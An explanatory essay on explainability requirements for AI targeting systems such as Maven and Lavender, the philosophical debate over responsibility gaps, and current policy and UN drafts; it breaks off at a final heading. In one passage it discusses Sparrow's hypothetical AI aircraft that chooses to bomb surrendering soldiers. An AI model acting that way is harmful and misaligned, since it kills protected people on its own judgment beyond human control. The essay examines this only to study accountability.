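# Explanation requirements for AI weapons: what explanation tools would have to do and how they would help assign responsibility for mistakes

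## What would it mean for a targeting algorithm to be explained?

A targeting algorithm is software that identifies, ranks or selects things or people to attack, whether or not a human approves the attack. Armed forces already rely on such software. The United States used Palantir's Maven Smart System in its 2026 war with Iran. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports defence officials' claim that they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. Israel has used a system called the Gospel in Gaza. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (Sullivan, 2024) notes that Israeli officials credited it with raising the supply of sites to attack from 50 a year to over 100 a day.

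Some philosophers, lawyers and governments hold that armed forces should use targeting software only if it comes with tools that explain its outputs. They want a commander to be able to question a recommendation before acting on it, and an investigator to find out afterwards why the wrong person was killed. Whether this demand is reasonable depends a good deal on what people mean by "explain" and which part of the long targeting process they want explained.

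### From sensor to strike

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses the targeting process in several published military doctrines into four phases: setting goals, identifying and listing targets, attacking, and assessing the result. In a hypothetical case, a drone films a lorry beside a barn, in a region where the enemy mounts rocket launchers on ordinary lorries.

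The process starts with data, which includes the drone's video and, in the case of Maven, satellite images, maps and written intelligence reports. Some of this material may be years old. After an American strike hit a girls' school in Iran, the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door, and that a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. Defense One (2026) interprets the strike as a sign that Maven moves targets along faster than people can check the steps, but the building's history alone does not show what the software contributed.

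Next, an image classifier takes a frame of the drone's video, which the computer stores as a grid of numbers, and returns a score for each of its categories, perhaps 0.86 for "rocket launcher", 0.11 for "civilian lorry" and 0.03 for "other". The scores add up to one and look like probabilities, but a score of 0.86 doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier is right 86 times in 100 on such pictures. Testers have to check that separately.

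A further step may combine the classifier's score with other records, such as a phone signal from an enemy unit near the barn two days earlier, into one number for ranking. Software can rate people in a similar way. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes an Israeli system, Lavender, that rates people in Gaza by their suspected affiliation with armed groups. According to media reports summarised in a separate Lieber Institute post, the scores run from one to one hundred and are based on patterns in labelled data about known members. The Israeli military disputes this account. In a reply quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied that it was a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack.

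A system nominates an input x as a target when its score, s(x), is greater than the engagement threshold, t. Somebody has to choose t, and every choice is a trade-off between missing real targets and flagging civilian objects. Suppose the region holds 1,000 lorries, of which 20 carry launchers. With t at 0.9, the system might flag 14 launchers and 6 civilian lorries. With t at 0.7, the same classifier might flag 19 launchers and 60 civilian lorries. The lorry by the barn, which scored 0.86, is a target only at the lower setting, so part of the explanation for its place on the list is that a person set t at 0.7. IEMed (2025), the European Institute of the Mediterranean, includes a low threshold for identifying targets among the concerns that critics have raised about Israel's systems.

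The decision and the strike come last. American policy requires humans to select all targets, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US forces in the Middle East, has insisted that humans will always make the final decisions while AI cuts work of hours or days to seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), which quotes him, reports that in an Army demonstration some years earlier, a team of 20 using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. The target may still pass through several people after that. According to Defense One, one US directorate converts the target database into a war plan, and another uses the plan to write orders for air units. The person who signs the order may never have seen the video frame showing the lorry.

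### With and without a human decision

Maven is a decision-support system, software that recommends targets or analyses to a human who decides. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. If the drone over the barn were autonomous in this sense, the score of 0.86 would itself trigger the attack.

Autonomous weapons need not involve artificial intelligence. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral organisation that works to protect victims of war, counts mines among them in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Under its definition, a weapon is autonomous if sensor information that matches a "target profile" triggers its use of force. A target profile is a general description, such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. A weapon that only navigates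 by itself does not qualify. Most autonomous weapons in service attack missiles, radars or warships, generally where no civilians are present, and almost all have a human supervisor who can step in.

A false identification can cause harm directly or indirectly. Blanchard and Bruun call the risk from an autonomous weapon direct, since a civilian whom the system classifies as a combatant comes under attack unless something intervenes. With decision support the risk is indirect, because a human must first accept the output and act on it. They add that the human may become a passive approver through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Some systems can work either way. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target that the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages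 it alone. The demand for explanations therefore covers both kinds of system, though an explanation could help at a different moment in each.

### What the law asks of the person who attacks

International humanitarian law is the law of armed conflict. Three of its rules, which Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, set out with their treaty sources, matter most here:

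- Distinction: attack only combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Never direct an attack at other civilians or at civilian objects.
- Proportionality: do not attack a military objective if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.
- Precautions: do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be disproportionate.

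Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.86 that a lorry near a barn carries a launcher. Distinction depends on whether the lorry really does carry one. Proportionality depends on who is asleep in the barn and how much this launcher matters today. Precautions include looking again before firing. The score is evidence about distinction but gives the commander no information about the barn. Even on distinction, it may go out of date. In the ICRC's example, a civilian vehicle that soldiers borrow to reach the front is a military objective only while they use it that way. In a 2025 submission to the UN, the ICRC said that the humans using a system, rather than the system itself, must comply with the law.

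### Hand-written rules and trained networks

Some target profiles are easy to explain. For example, designers might program a munition to attack air-defence radars by storing a range of frequencies and a range of pulse rates typical of one enemy radar. The munition then attacks any source whose signal falls inside both ranges. Boulanin and colleagues describe rules-based systems of this sort by the formula "if x happens, do y". A full explanation of why the munition struck a particular antenna would state the signal's frequency and pulse rate, the stored ranges, and which engineers chose them.

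A neural network learns to identify targets from examples instead of following a rule that someone wrote. Developers collect many pictures with labels such as "launcher" and "civilian lorry", and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs mostly match the labels. To classify a new picture, the network multiplies the numbers that represent the picture by weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple fixed function. Each later layer does the same with the results of the layer before it, and the last layer produces a score for each label.

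An engineer with access can print every weight and repeat every multiplication. But no single weight stands for "launch rail", and the engineer could not learn from the printout why the lorry scored 0.86 when a similar one scored 0.2. A system is opaque when the people who rely on it cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Sullivan distinguishes opacity caused by deliberate secrecy, by a lack of technical knowledge, and by a mismatch between how a network computes and how people reason. He considers the mismatch the hardest to deal with; declassifying the system and educating its users would not remove it. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), a paper on military uses of opaque systems, suggests that many existing systems may never be transparent, and that training on more data will tend to make transparency harder to achieve. How far this forecast holds depends on what explanation tools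 turn out to be able to do.

### Four properties that people run together

*AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026), following the computer scientists Doshi-Velez and Kim, defines explainability in general terms as the ability to explain or represent a system's behaviour in a way that humans can understand. Predictability is how well people can foresee what the system will do in given circumstances. Blanchard and Bruun define reliability as the property that a system will function as intended for a given time in a given environment. Traceability is the ability to follow an output back to the data, model version, settings and people behind it.

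The literature does not distinguish these properties consistently. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, groups explainability, predictability and reliability under transparency. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) treats a user's understanding of how a result came about as part of traceability, though such understanding is closer to explainability as defined above. The distinctions matter because a supplier can deliver one property without another.

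Suppose the lorry classifier labels 98 of every 100 test pictures correctly. By accident, nearly all the developers' pictures of launchers came from the desert and nearly all their pictures of civilian lorries came from towns, so its scores depend largely on sand. The classifier is reliable in the desert campaign for which the army bought it, though nobody can explain how it works. The army then moves it to a farming district with sandy tracks, where it starts flagging farmers' lorries as launchers. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, has this kind of failure in mind when he asks, in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), whether good test results can justify using a system that may be reaching right answers for wrong reasons.

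The radar munition, by contrast, follows a fully explainable rule, but it is unreliable near harbours if a civilian harbour radar happens to transmit inside the stored ranges. It may also be unpredictable in use, since whoever launches it does not know which radar will switch on or who will be standing next to it. Traceability is also separate from explanation. A perfect log of the attack on the lorry would record the video frame, the classifier version, the threshold and the name of the officer who approved the strike, but it would not explain why that frame scored 0.86. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, asks for two of the properties together: AI should do what people expect of it, and do so for intelligible reasons.

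### A second tool pointed at the first

An explanation tool, or meta-tool, reports why another algorithm gave a particular output. It does not find targets itself. An analyst gives it the classifier and the frame with the lorry, and gets back some account of why the classifier gave 0.86.

The explanation may be a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a share of the credit for the output, often shown as a coloured map over the image. If most of the colour lies on the rails behind the driver's cab, the analyst has some reason for confidence, but if it lies on the sand, the analyst has a reason to stop. The explanation may instead be a counterfactual, which states what change to the input would have changed the output. For example, removing the tarpaulin from the image might lower the score to 0.4 and take the lorry off the list. Experiments are needed to find out how such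 tools arrive at their answers and how often those answers are right.

The explanation tool is a second piece of software and can make its own mistakes. Its explanation can look sensible but name factors that had little to do with the score. Such an explanation has low faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation names the factors that produced the output. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* cautions that models with explanations attached can be just as opaque in practice as models without them.

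The tool also explains only the algorithm it is applied to. A coloured map of the barn and the lorry does not show that someone lowered the threshold last week. If the error behind the strike on the Iranian school lay in an old entry about who used the building, a map of pixels would not have helped the investigators, who would have needed a record of where the entry came from and who had last checked it.

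Explanations also differ in scope. Some explain why a particular lorry got its score, while others describe what the classifier's scores generally depend on and where it tends to fail. An analyst may be able to explain one lorry's score but not the next one's, and a general account, such as "the scores depend heavily on background", does not establish what happened on a particular night.

### Who wants an explanation, and when

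Several groups of people ask for explanations of targeting software, at different times and for different purposes.

- Developers want one before anyone uses the system, and they want it for the system as a whole, so that they can find the problem with the sand and repair it. The testers and lawyers who review new weapons for a government want much the same. Boothby thinks that testers need a complete list of the factors that can make a system go wrong, and must test for each.
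- An operator has a recommendation on the screen and perhaps minutes, or less, to deal with it. The useful explanation concerns this one target, and has to be short enough to read and specific enough to give grounds for saying no.
- A commander needs to know beforehand how the system behaves in this district, in this weather, with these people about. With decision support, an explanation of the single target can follow before the strike. With an autonomous weapon it cannot, because at activation nobody yet knows what the target will be. The ICRC concludes that commanders must assess in advance the lawfulness of every strike the weapon might make while it is active, and for that they need an account of the whole system.
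- An investigator arrives weeks or months later and wants one decision reconstructed, together with the log: which data, which version, which threshold, who approved. Time is less of a constraint, so the explanation can be long and technical, provided that someone kept the records.
- The victim's family wants to know why their relative died and who answers for it, in ordinary language. A coloured map is of little use to them. They are also the least likely to get anything, since Sullivan expects information about how military targeting systems work to remain classified at the highest level, and thinks it appropriate that it should. If nobody else can reconstruct the decision either, the family may be left with what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible, though it would seem that someone should be.

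## Why would responsibility for a killing depend on an explanation?

Usually someone is responsible for what a machine does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, illustrates this with a candle. People know roughly how to use one and what it will do. An owner who lights it in the ordinary way and burns the house down is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles do not normally explode. Users learn what to expect from written instructions or common knowledge. This transfers control from the maker to the user, and whoever has control is responsible.

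A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory does not fit this arrangement, because nobody can write instructions that cover everything it will do. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that stores pictures of the ground it crosses, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses them to choose its route. When it drives into a hole, the operator on Earth has not steered it there, and the programmer, who wrote a sensible learning procedure, has never seen the pictures the route depended on.

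Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, takes the problem to war. He imagines an aircraft, run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft even has reasons of a sort, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Who should stand trial? Combined, the two arguments run as follows:

1. It is wrong to use a weapon if, in the typical case, nobody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
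2. People can fairly answer for a death only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
3. When a weapon chooses its own targets, neither its makers nor the commander who launches it have that knowledge and control.
4. The weapon cannot answer for the death either.
5. Therefore nobody can.
6. Therefore it is wrong to use such weapons.

Premises 2 and 3 come from Matthias. He did not draw Sparrow's conclusion, because he thought it was unrealistic to give up learning machines and that law and morality would have to adapt.

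Sparrow defends premise 1 mainly by appealing to respect. He thinks we treat people like vermin if we kill them without anyone accepting responsibility. He also argues that courts could not prosecute war crimes if nobody could identify those responsible. The premise concerns the typical case because he allows for accidents. Comparing a missile strike with a flood makes the premise more plausible. A family who lose their home to a flood have nobody to blame. But dozens of people contribute to a missile strike, so it would be strange to tell a family who lost their home to one that they have nobody to blame either.

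For premise 3, Sparrow considers each candidate for responsibility in turn. Programmers are responsible if they were negligent, but not if they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets. Once the weapon makes its own choices, blaming its programmers is like blaming parents for what their adult children do. Armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do with long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the fire accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow thinks this is reasonable for existing weapons but unfair once a weapon really chooses, because the officer would be blamed for something outside their control. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but are too young to be held responsible for what they do. For premise 4, he argues that holding a machine responsible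 would require being able to punish it, and that punishment requires a capacity for suffering that people would take seriously.

The argument has less force against the software that armies use now. If engineers freeze a classifier's weights before delivery, it does not keep learning in the field, and its makers can test exactly what they deliver. It also has no purposes of its own. But neural networks are still opaque, a problem Matthias also discusses. Even the makers have to infer what a network has learned by observing how it behaves on test inputs. Sparrow thinks that a version of the problem arises even when a human makes the final decision. His example is a pilot whose cockpit display marks each aircraft as friend or foe. If the software behind the display is wrong and the pilot fires, it is unclear how much the pilot is to blame.

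Some critics reject the conclusion that nobody can answer for the death. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree that someone must be responsible, but think a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance with a "blank check". This in effect denies premise 2, since responsibility would then rest on consent. It would give a court a defendant but do less for the relatives, who on Sparrow's view are entitled to know the reasons for the death as well as who is responsible, because a general who signed months earlier would not know the reasons. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, notes that philosophers still dispute whether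 responsibility is ever absent in such cases, but holds that opacity makes it harder to give reasons afterwards either way. So even if premise 3 is false, an investigator might need an explanation to find a responsible person who exists but is hard to identify.

### Knowing what one is doing

One group of philosophers uses premise 2 to argue from the gap to explanation tools. They write about hiring software, and they want a human to make the final decision because that person is at least a clear candidate for responsibility, but they don't think this is sufficient. Under the epistemic condition, a person is directly responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing, under the description that matters. Suppose someone flips a light switch and, through a freak wiring fault, electrocutes a neighbour. They knew they were turning on a light but had no way of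 knowing they were electrocuting anyone, so they are responsible only for flipping the switch.

Suppose a personnel manager rejects a Black woman's application because well-regarded software ranked her low, and the ranking depended on her race and sex. He knows that he is rejecting her but has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her. An explanation of the ranking would have changed that, even if it listed only her college, hobbies and postcode, because he might have recognised a historically Black college and become suspicious.

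The philosophers then suppose that the manager and the software disagree. The manager has read the applications himself and put this woman in his top three, for good but inconclusive reasons, but the software leaves her out. It may be biased, or its ranking may reflect a real pattern that he has missed, for instance that applicants with her combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. He cannot tell which, so his choice is arbitrary whether he follows the software or not. They conclude that unexplained advice is pointless when it agrees with the human, and that when it disagrees with a human who is open to persuasion, it takes away their understanding of what they are doing and therefore their responsibility for it.

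Suppose an analyst has watched a lorry beside a barn for an hour and seen people loading hay. She thinks it belongs to a farmer, but she isn't certain, because launcher crews have posed as farmers before. The classifier gives the lorry a score of 0.86 for "rocket launcher". That score might depend on the sandy track, or on the outline of rails under the tarpaulin, which she overlooked. If she approves the strike, she may kill a farming family, and if she refuses, the launcher may fire that night. Without some explanation of the score, she has no good way to choose.

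The dilemma is weaker than it seems. If the software's judgement is independent of the analyst's, their agreement is useful, because two independent judgements are better evidence than one. When they disagree, she has some basis for choosing if she knows how often she and the classifier have each been right in similar conditions. Whether this kind of tested reliability can replace explanation altogether is a separate dispute.

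The philosophers think that the best explanations give reasons. By a system's "reasons" they mean only the information that helped to determine its output, and they make no claim that software reasons as people do. A reason explanation would list the most important of these considerations, show which counted for the recommendation and which against, and give their weights. The analyst could then find out what she and the system disagree about:

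- They may disagree about a fact. The system's output might depend on a phone signal from an enemy unit near the barn, when she knows that her own side captured that phone last week.
- They may disagree about what a fact shows. Both might take account of the tarpaulin, which the system treats as a sign of concealment and she treats as ordinary on a hay lorry in the rainy season.

A counterfactual is less useful for this purpose because it can be compatible with more than one reason for the system's decision. Suppose the tool reports that the system would have flagged a second lorry if the lorry had not been parked beside a barn. The system might have counted the barn as evidence against a launcher, because farm vehicles park beside barns. Or the barn's shadow might have stopped it from counting the rails as evidence for one. The analyst, who knows that crews hide launchers beside barns, would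 reject the first as a reason to ignore the lorry, but the second would be a good reason to fly past again in better light.

The argument is weaker for killing than for hiring. Discriminating means deciding on certain grounds, so a manager who doesn't know the grounds doesn't know that he is discriminating. Killing a farmer by mistake is wrong whatever the software's score depended on. The analyst could find out that the lorry is a farmer's without any explanation of the classifier, by sending a second drone or telephoning someone in the village. An explanation is one way to meet the epistemic condition, and it is essential only when she has no time or means to check otherwise. Hiring is a closer parallel for systems that rate people, where the hidden ground might be someone's neighbourhood or relatives.

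The philosophers also allow an exception. They accept that autonomous weapons may have to make decisions too quickly to hand them over to a human with an explanation, and that it may be permissible to leave a responsibility gap in such cases if the machine is clearly better than a human. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, moves the explanation to an earlier stage. Operators would run the weapon in simulations, study its explanations and then decide which tasks to delegate to it. If it later attacked civilians, responsibility could be traced to whoever made that decision. This would restore some of the knowledge that the commander lacks under premise 3, but only about how the weapon generally behaves, and the proposal depends on the success of explanation research.

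### Do people know their own reasons?

The epistemic argument assumes that a human who decides without software knows what the decision is based on. Molly Kovite, a legal adviser at the American Red Cross, doubts this in *I, Black Box* (2019), which describes a patient whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of his brain. Researchers showed a chicken foot to the left half, which handles most language, and a snow shovel to the right half. Asked what he had seen, he pointed to the foot with one hand and the shovel with the other. Asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed, instead of saying that he had no idea about the shovel.

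Other people do this too. In one experiment, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent, but they said they chose it because of the box or because their mothers used it. In another, subjects chose the more attractive of two photographs, and researchers sometimes then handed them the one they had rejected. The subjects noticed only a quarter of the time, and otherwise gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

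If responsibility required accurate knowledge of one's own reasons, it seems that hardly anyone would be responsible for anything. So Kovite's examples cast doubt on the epistemic condition, or at least on any version strict enough to exclude opaque software but not people. Matthias similarly concedes in a footnote that we cannot look into other people's heads and have to infer what they know and intend from how they behave. He says we find out what a neural network has learned in the same way.

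The evidence does not justify general scepticism about people's explanations of their own decisions, because the patient's brain was unusual and the experiments involved trivial choices. Kovite also reports that people do identify influences on their decisions that are noticeable and that they find plausible. Her military cases are more speculative. She thinks Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be false in 1983, probably acted more on a gut feeling than on the reasons he gave, but she can only infer this.

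Buijsman replies that people explain themselves imperfectly, but others can still judge the reasons they give. One of Kovite's own cases supports him. In 2015 American forces destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, having mistaken it for a nearby building that held Taliban fighters. Before the strike, one of the aircrew asked whether the people outside might be civilians. Someone on the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people must be hostile. This assumed what the airman was questioning. Even if it was not the speaker's real reason, anyone who heard it could have noticed that it was circular and objected, whereas a bare score gives no reasoning to object to.

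A further reply is that we can explain human decisions from outside, through people's circumstances and training. Kovite explains a 2011 strike this way. American soldiers in Afghanistan mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men building a fighting position, and she points out that the soldiers had come under attack there every day of the previous week. But investigators could also explain software from outside, by looking at its training pictures, so this reply doesn't clearly distinguish people from machines. Kovite concludes in favour of explanation tools, arguing that if they work, the machine's decisions might be easier to understand and correct than a soldier's.

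### Stating the facts that made the target lawful

Whatever theory of blame one accepts, a commander who attacks needs grounds for believing that the target is lawful and may later have to state them. Sullivan, writing for the Lieber Institute, observes that under international humanitarian law the legality of an action often depends on whether the explanation offered for it is true. He compares this to domestic law, where police officers must state the evidence that justifies an arrest and judges write opinions to support their rulings.

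He then argues that opaque software weakens the commander's position under each of the main rules of attack. Distinction is hardest when civilians may be taking a direct part in the fighting. According to a US Navy handbook he quotes, international law does not define direct participation, and combatants must make an "honest determination" from all the relevant facts available. An officer who has only the system's verdict lacks those facts. Under proportionality, the system's recommendation may already weigh civilian harm against military advantage in a way the commander cannot see. Germany's position that military advantage cannot be calculated in the abstract makes this hidden weighing more of a problem.

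Precautions include verifying the target, which is hard to do without knowing why it was nominated. Suppose the lorry's ranking is partly based on the phone signal from two days earlier. The officer then reads a separate intelligence report about a signal near the barn. It is the same signal, but she takes the report as independent confirmation and approves the strike. She has counted one piece of evidence twice, and she could not have known this from the score.

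Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, reach a similar conclusion about robotic weapons, though they do not cover software that only advises. They find that humanitarian law does not regulate opaque AI directly, but that a fully opaque system could put a state in breach, because people who cannot foresee or explain what it does cannot fulfil key duties. They think states have to balance transparency against performance rather than maximise transparency, and they admit that this is difficult.

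Even with these arguments, the law can be read more narrowly. The duty concerns facts about the target, and a commander can know a lot about a target without knowing much about software, just as officers rely on radar sets whose electronics they don't understand. If the analyst has seen the launch rails on the video, she can state a lawful ground for the strike and the score hardly matters. The legal argument is strongest when the score is all she has. A score of 0.86 is only evidence of a fact that would make the lorry a military objective, and she cannot say how good that evidence is.

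Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. When his daughter hits her brother, he wants to know why, but when she suddenly starts dancing, he doesn't mind if she can't say why. He thinks requiring AI as such to be explainable is as misguided as requiring it of children. If he is right, the fact that a killing needs an explanation doesn't show that the software involved needs an explanation tool. The killing must still be explained, since Robbins lists weapons targeting among the decisions that always require an explanation. On his view, an officer who orders a strike on a hunch and cannot justify it does wrong in the same way as one who follows an opaque score.

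Robbins recommends a stricter approach than many supporters of explanation tools want. He would keep machine learning out of any decision that requires an explanation and allow only handwritten rules, like the radar munition's stored frequencies. He thinks explanation tools cannot make machine learning acceptable in these decisions, because an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable, and anyone who knows that could write them into an ordinary program.

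This last step seems mistaken for images. The analyst knows that launch rails are an acceptable ground for attack and that sand is not, but she could not write a rule that finds launch rails in a grid of numbers under every angle and light. Engineers use machine learning for that part of the job, and an accurate feature attribution could show her whether the network had relied on the rails or the sand. Robbins's objection is more troublesome for systems that rate people as suspected fighters, where it may be unclear which patterns of behaviour are acceptable grounds. There an explanation might list the patterns without helping the officer judge whether they justify an attack.

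Buijsman agrees with Robbins that the final decision is what people must be able to explain, but he does not think this rules out opaque software. He would avoid systems whose output is close to the decision itself, such as "attack this lorry", because the human is then reduced to checking. An opaque system could still, for example, point a camera at lorries that deserve a closer look and leave the analyst to establish for herself what they are carrying. She could then give her reasons for approving a strike without mentioning the system. This takes time, and the pace that defence officials claimed for Maven in Iran works out at over 20 targets an hour. Without knowing how many people shared the work, we can't tell whether they could establish their own grounds for each one. Buijsman's solution does not work for autonomous weapons, because nobody decides on the particular target.

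### What the bereaved are owed

So far the explanation has been for the attacker or for someone judging the attacker. *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on the harm caused by weapons, adds the people who suffer the attack. Article 36 uses "explicability" for the principle that people should be able to understand a technology's inner workings, so that someone can be held accountable for its use. It points out that civilian policy and law on automated data processing already impose this duty, both as a requirement on the system and as part of the response to people whom the processing has harmed. It argues that the need is greater for weapons because the harms are so severe. A legal requirement of explicability would prohibit some kinds of system outright and make it easier to judge how armed forces used the rest.

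Robbins's account is a problem for the second form of the duty. He holds that the explanation is for the system's user, because its purpose is to let a human accept, challenge or overrule the output. A heat map of a brain scan helps the doctor but would probably be useless to the patient. A loan applicant who learns that her debts were too high for her income can't judge whether they really were. By the same reasoning, an explanation of the classifier's score is for the analyst, not for a dead farmer's family.

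But Robbins allows that people affected by a decision should sometimes get an explanation for other purposes, such as contesting a mistake. The family cannot contest the strike in time to change anything. Their claim is closer to Sparrow's, that grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible for a death and what their reasons were. "The officer who approved the strike took your father's lorry for a rocket launcher, because it had been parked where an enemy phone had been two days before" would largely meet that claim without mentioning weights or pixels. It might also be possible to tell them this without revealing the system's design.

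Someone has to be able to find out why a strike was approved. If the officer saw only the software's score, her only truthful answer is that she followed its recommendation. The family of the person killed and the investigator will then both ask why the software recommended the strike, so an explanation of the decision has to include an explanation of the software.

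## Do any rules require explainable targeting systems today?

No treaty requires armed forces to use only targeting systems they can explain. Some governments have policies that set a weaker requirement for their own forces. In the summer of 2026, a UN draft contained the word "explainability" until diplomats removed it during negotiations. The existing rules on attack may require explanations indirectly, as Sullivan argues and as Kwik and Van Engers also argue, but that depends on how one interprets duties that do not mention software.

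The policies and drafts differ on what people must be able to understand, which people must understand it, and what happens if they can't.

### National and alliance policies

In the United States, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, governs autonomy in weapon systems. It permits autonomous weapons if commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Any use of artificial intelligence in these weapons must also be consistent with ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020.

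NATO included a principle of "explainability and traceability" in its 2021 strategy on artificial intelligence. Britain's defence ministry included a similar principle, "understanding", in its 2022 policy. In 2024 it issued an internal directive, JSP 936, on how project teams should apply its principles. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Dozens of states have endorsed the declaration, but it is not legally binding.

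| Text | What people must be able to understand | Who must understand it | If they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive and ethical principles | The weapon's interface; the technology, its development and its methods of operation | Trained operators; "relevant personnel" | Senior officials can refuse approval |
| NATO principle | AI applications, to an "appropriate" degree | Not stated | Not stated |
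| British principle | AI systems and their outputs, to an "appropriate" degree | "Relevant individuals" | A matter for the ministry |
| Political Declaration | Methods, data sources and documentation; capabilities and limitations | Defence personnel; people who use the system or approve its use | Nothing, legally |

The British principle comes closest to requiring an explanation tool, because it covers outputs as well as systems and designers must build in the means of understanding them. If the ministry bought the lorry classifier, an analyst could reasonably complain that she did not understand the score of 0.86. Her complaint might still fail, because the ministry could reply that she knows how often the classifier is right in such conditions, and that this is an appropriate understanding for someone in her job.

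The American wording is easier to satisfy without an explanation tool. An operator can understand an interface if she can tell whether the weapon is active and how to switch it off. Engineers can document every training picture without knowing why the system scored one lorry higher than another.

The American directive is the clearest about consequences, though. Senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before the military fields them, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The directive concerns weapons, so it doesn't obviously apply to software like Maven that only recommends targets. The ethical principles do apply to such software, but they don't require that review.

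None of the four gives outside investigators or victims' families a right to an explanation. The EU's AI Act goes further for civilian systems. It requires that people who use high-risk systems be able to interpret the output, and it lets people affected by certain decisions ask for an explanation. But it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act may therefore entitle someone refused a loan because of a computer's score to an explanation, but not the family of someone killed because of a targeting algorithm. If an army passed its targeting software to a police force, the exclusion would no longer cover it.

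### A ban on weapons that nobody can predict

Since 2021, the ICRC has called on states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It repeated the call for a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons in November 2026, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), and also wants to prohibit those that directly target people. This proposal does not bind any state.

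The proposal concerns a weapon's effects, meaning what it will hit, where and when. A commander could explain these without being able to explain the classifier's calculations. If she sends an autonomous weapon over open sea where every vessel for fifty miles is an enemy warship, she can explain why it will hit a warship even if its classifier is opaque. Over the farming district, she would need to know far more about how the classifier tells launchers from lorries.

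For this reason the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also recommends restricting autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. That would rule out attacks on a civilian vehicle that soldiers borrow, which may be back in civilian use when the weapon strikes. No explanation of the weapon's image classifier would help in such a case, since the classifier might have identified the vehicle correctly. The restriction would remove many of the cases in which a commander most needs an explanation, but a weapon confined to rocket launchers could still mistake a farmer's lorry for one.

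### How "explainable" entered the UN text

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others, but not autonomous weapons (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Its 128 parties work by consensus, so a few determined governments can block specific wording. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts chaired by Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch worked on "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning building blocks for a future agreement that might or might not be binding.

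The 18 December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) did not contain the word "explainable". It would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. Under the draft, states should also test the weapon and train operators and the chain of command to ensure an understanding of its capabilities, limitations and likely effects. The human-machine interface should be "understandable".

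The draft listed those last measures as recommendations, additional to states' legal obligations. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign organizations, objected to this in *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the group's March session, and wanted the measures to become legal requirements.

The draft report of July 2026 was more demanding. According to the ICRC's working paper, paragraph 39(c) required "predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability" in the operation and functioning of autonomous weapons. The ICRC urged states to keep the paragraph. It thought the paragraph, together with the prohibition on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate, would put into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

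### The argument over four words

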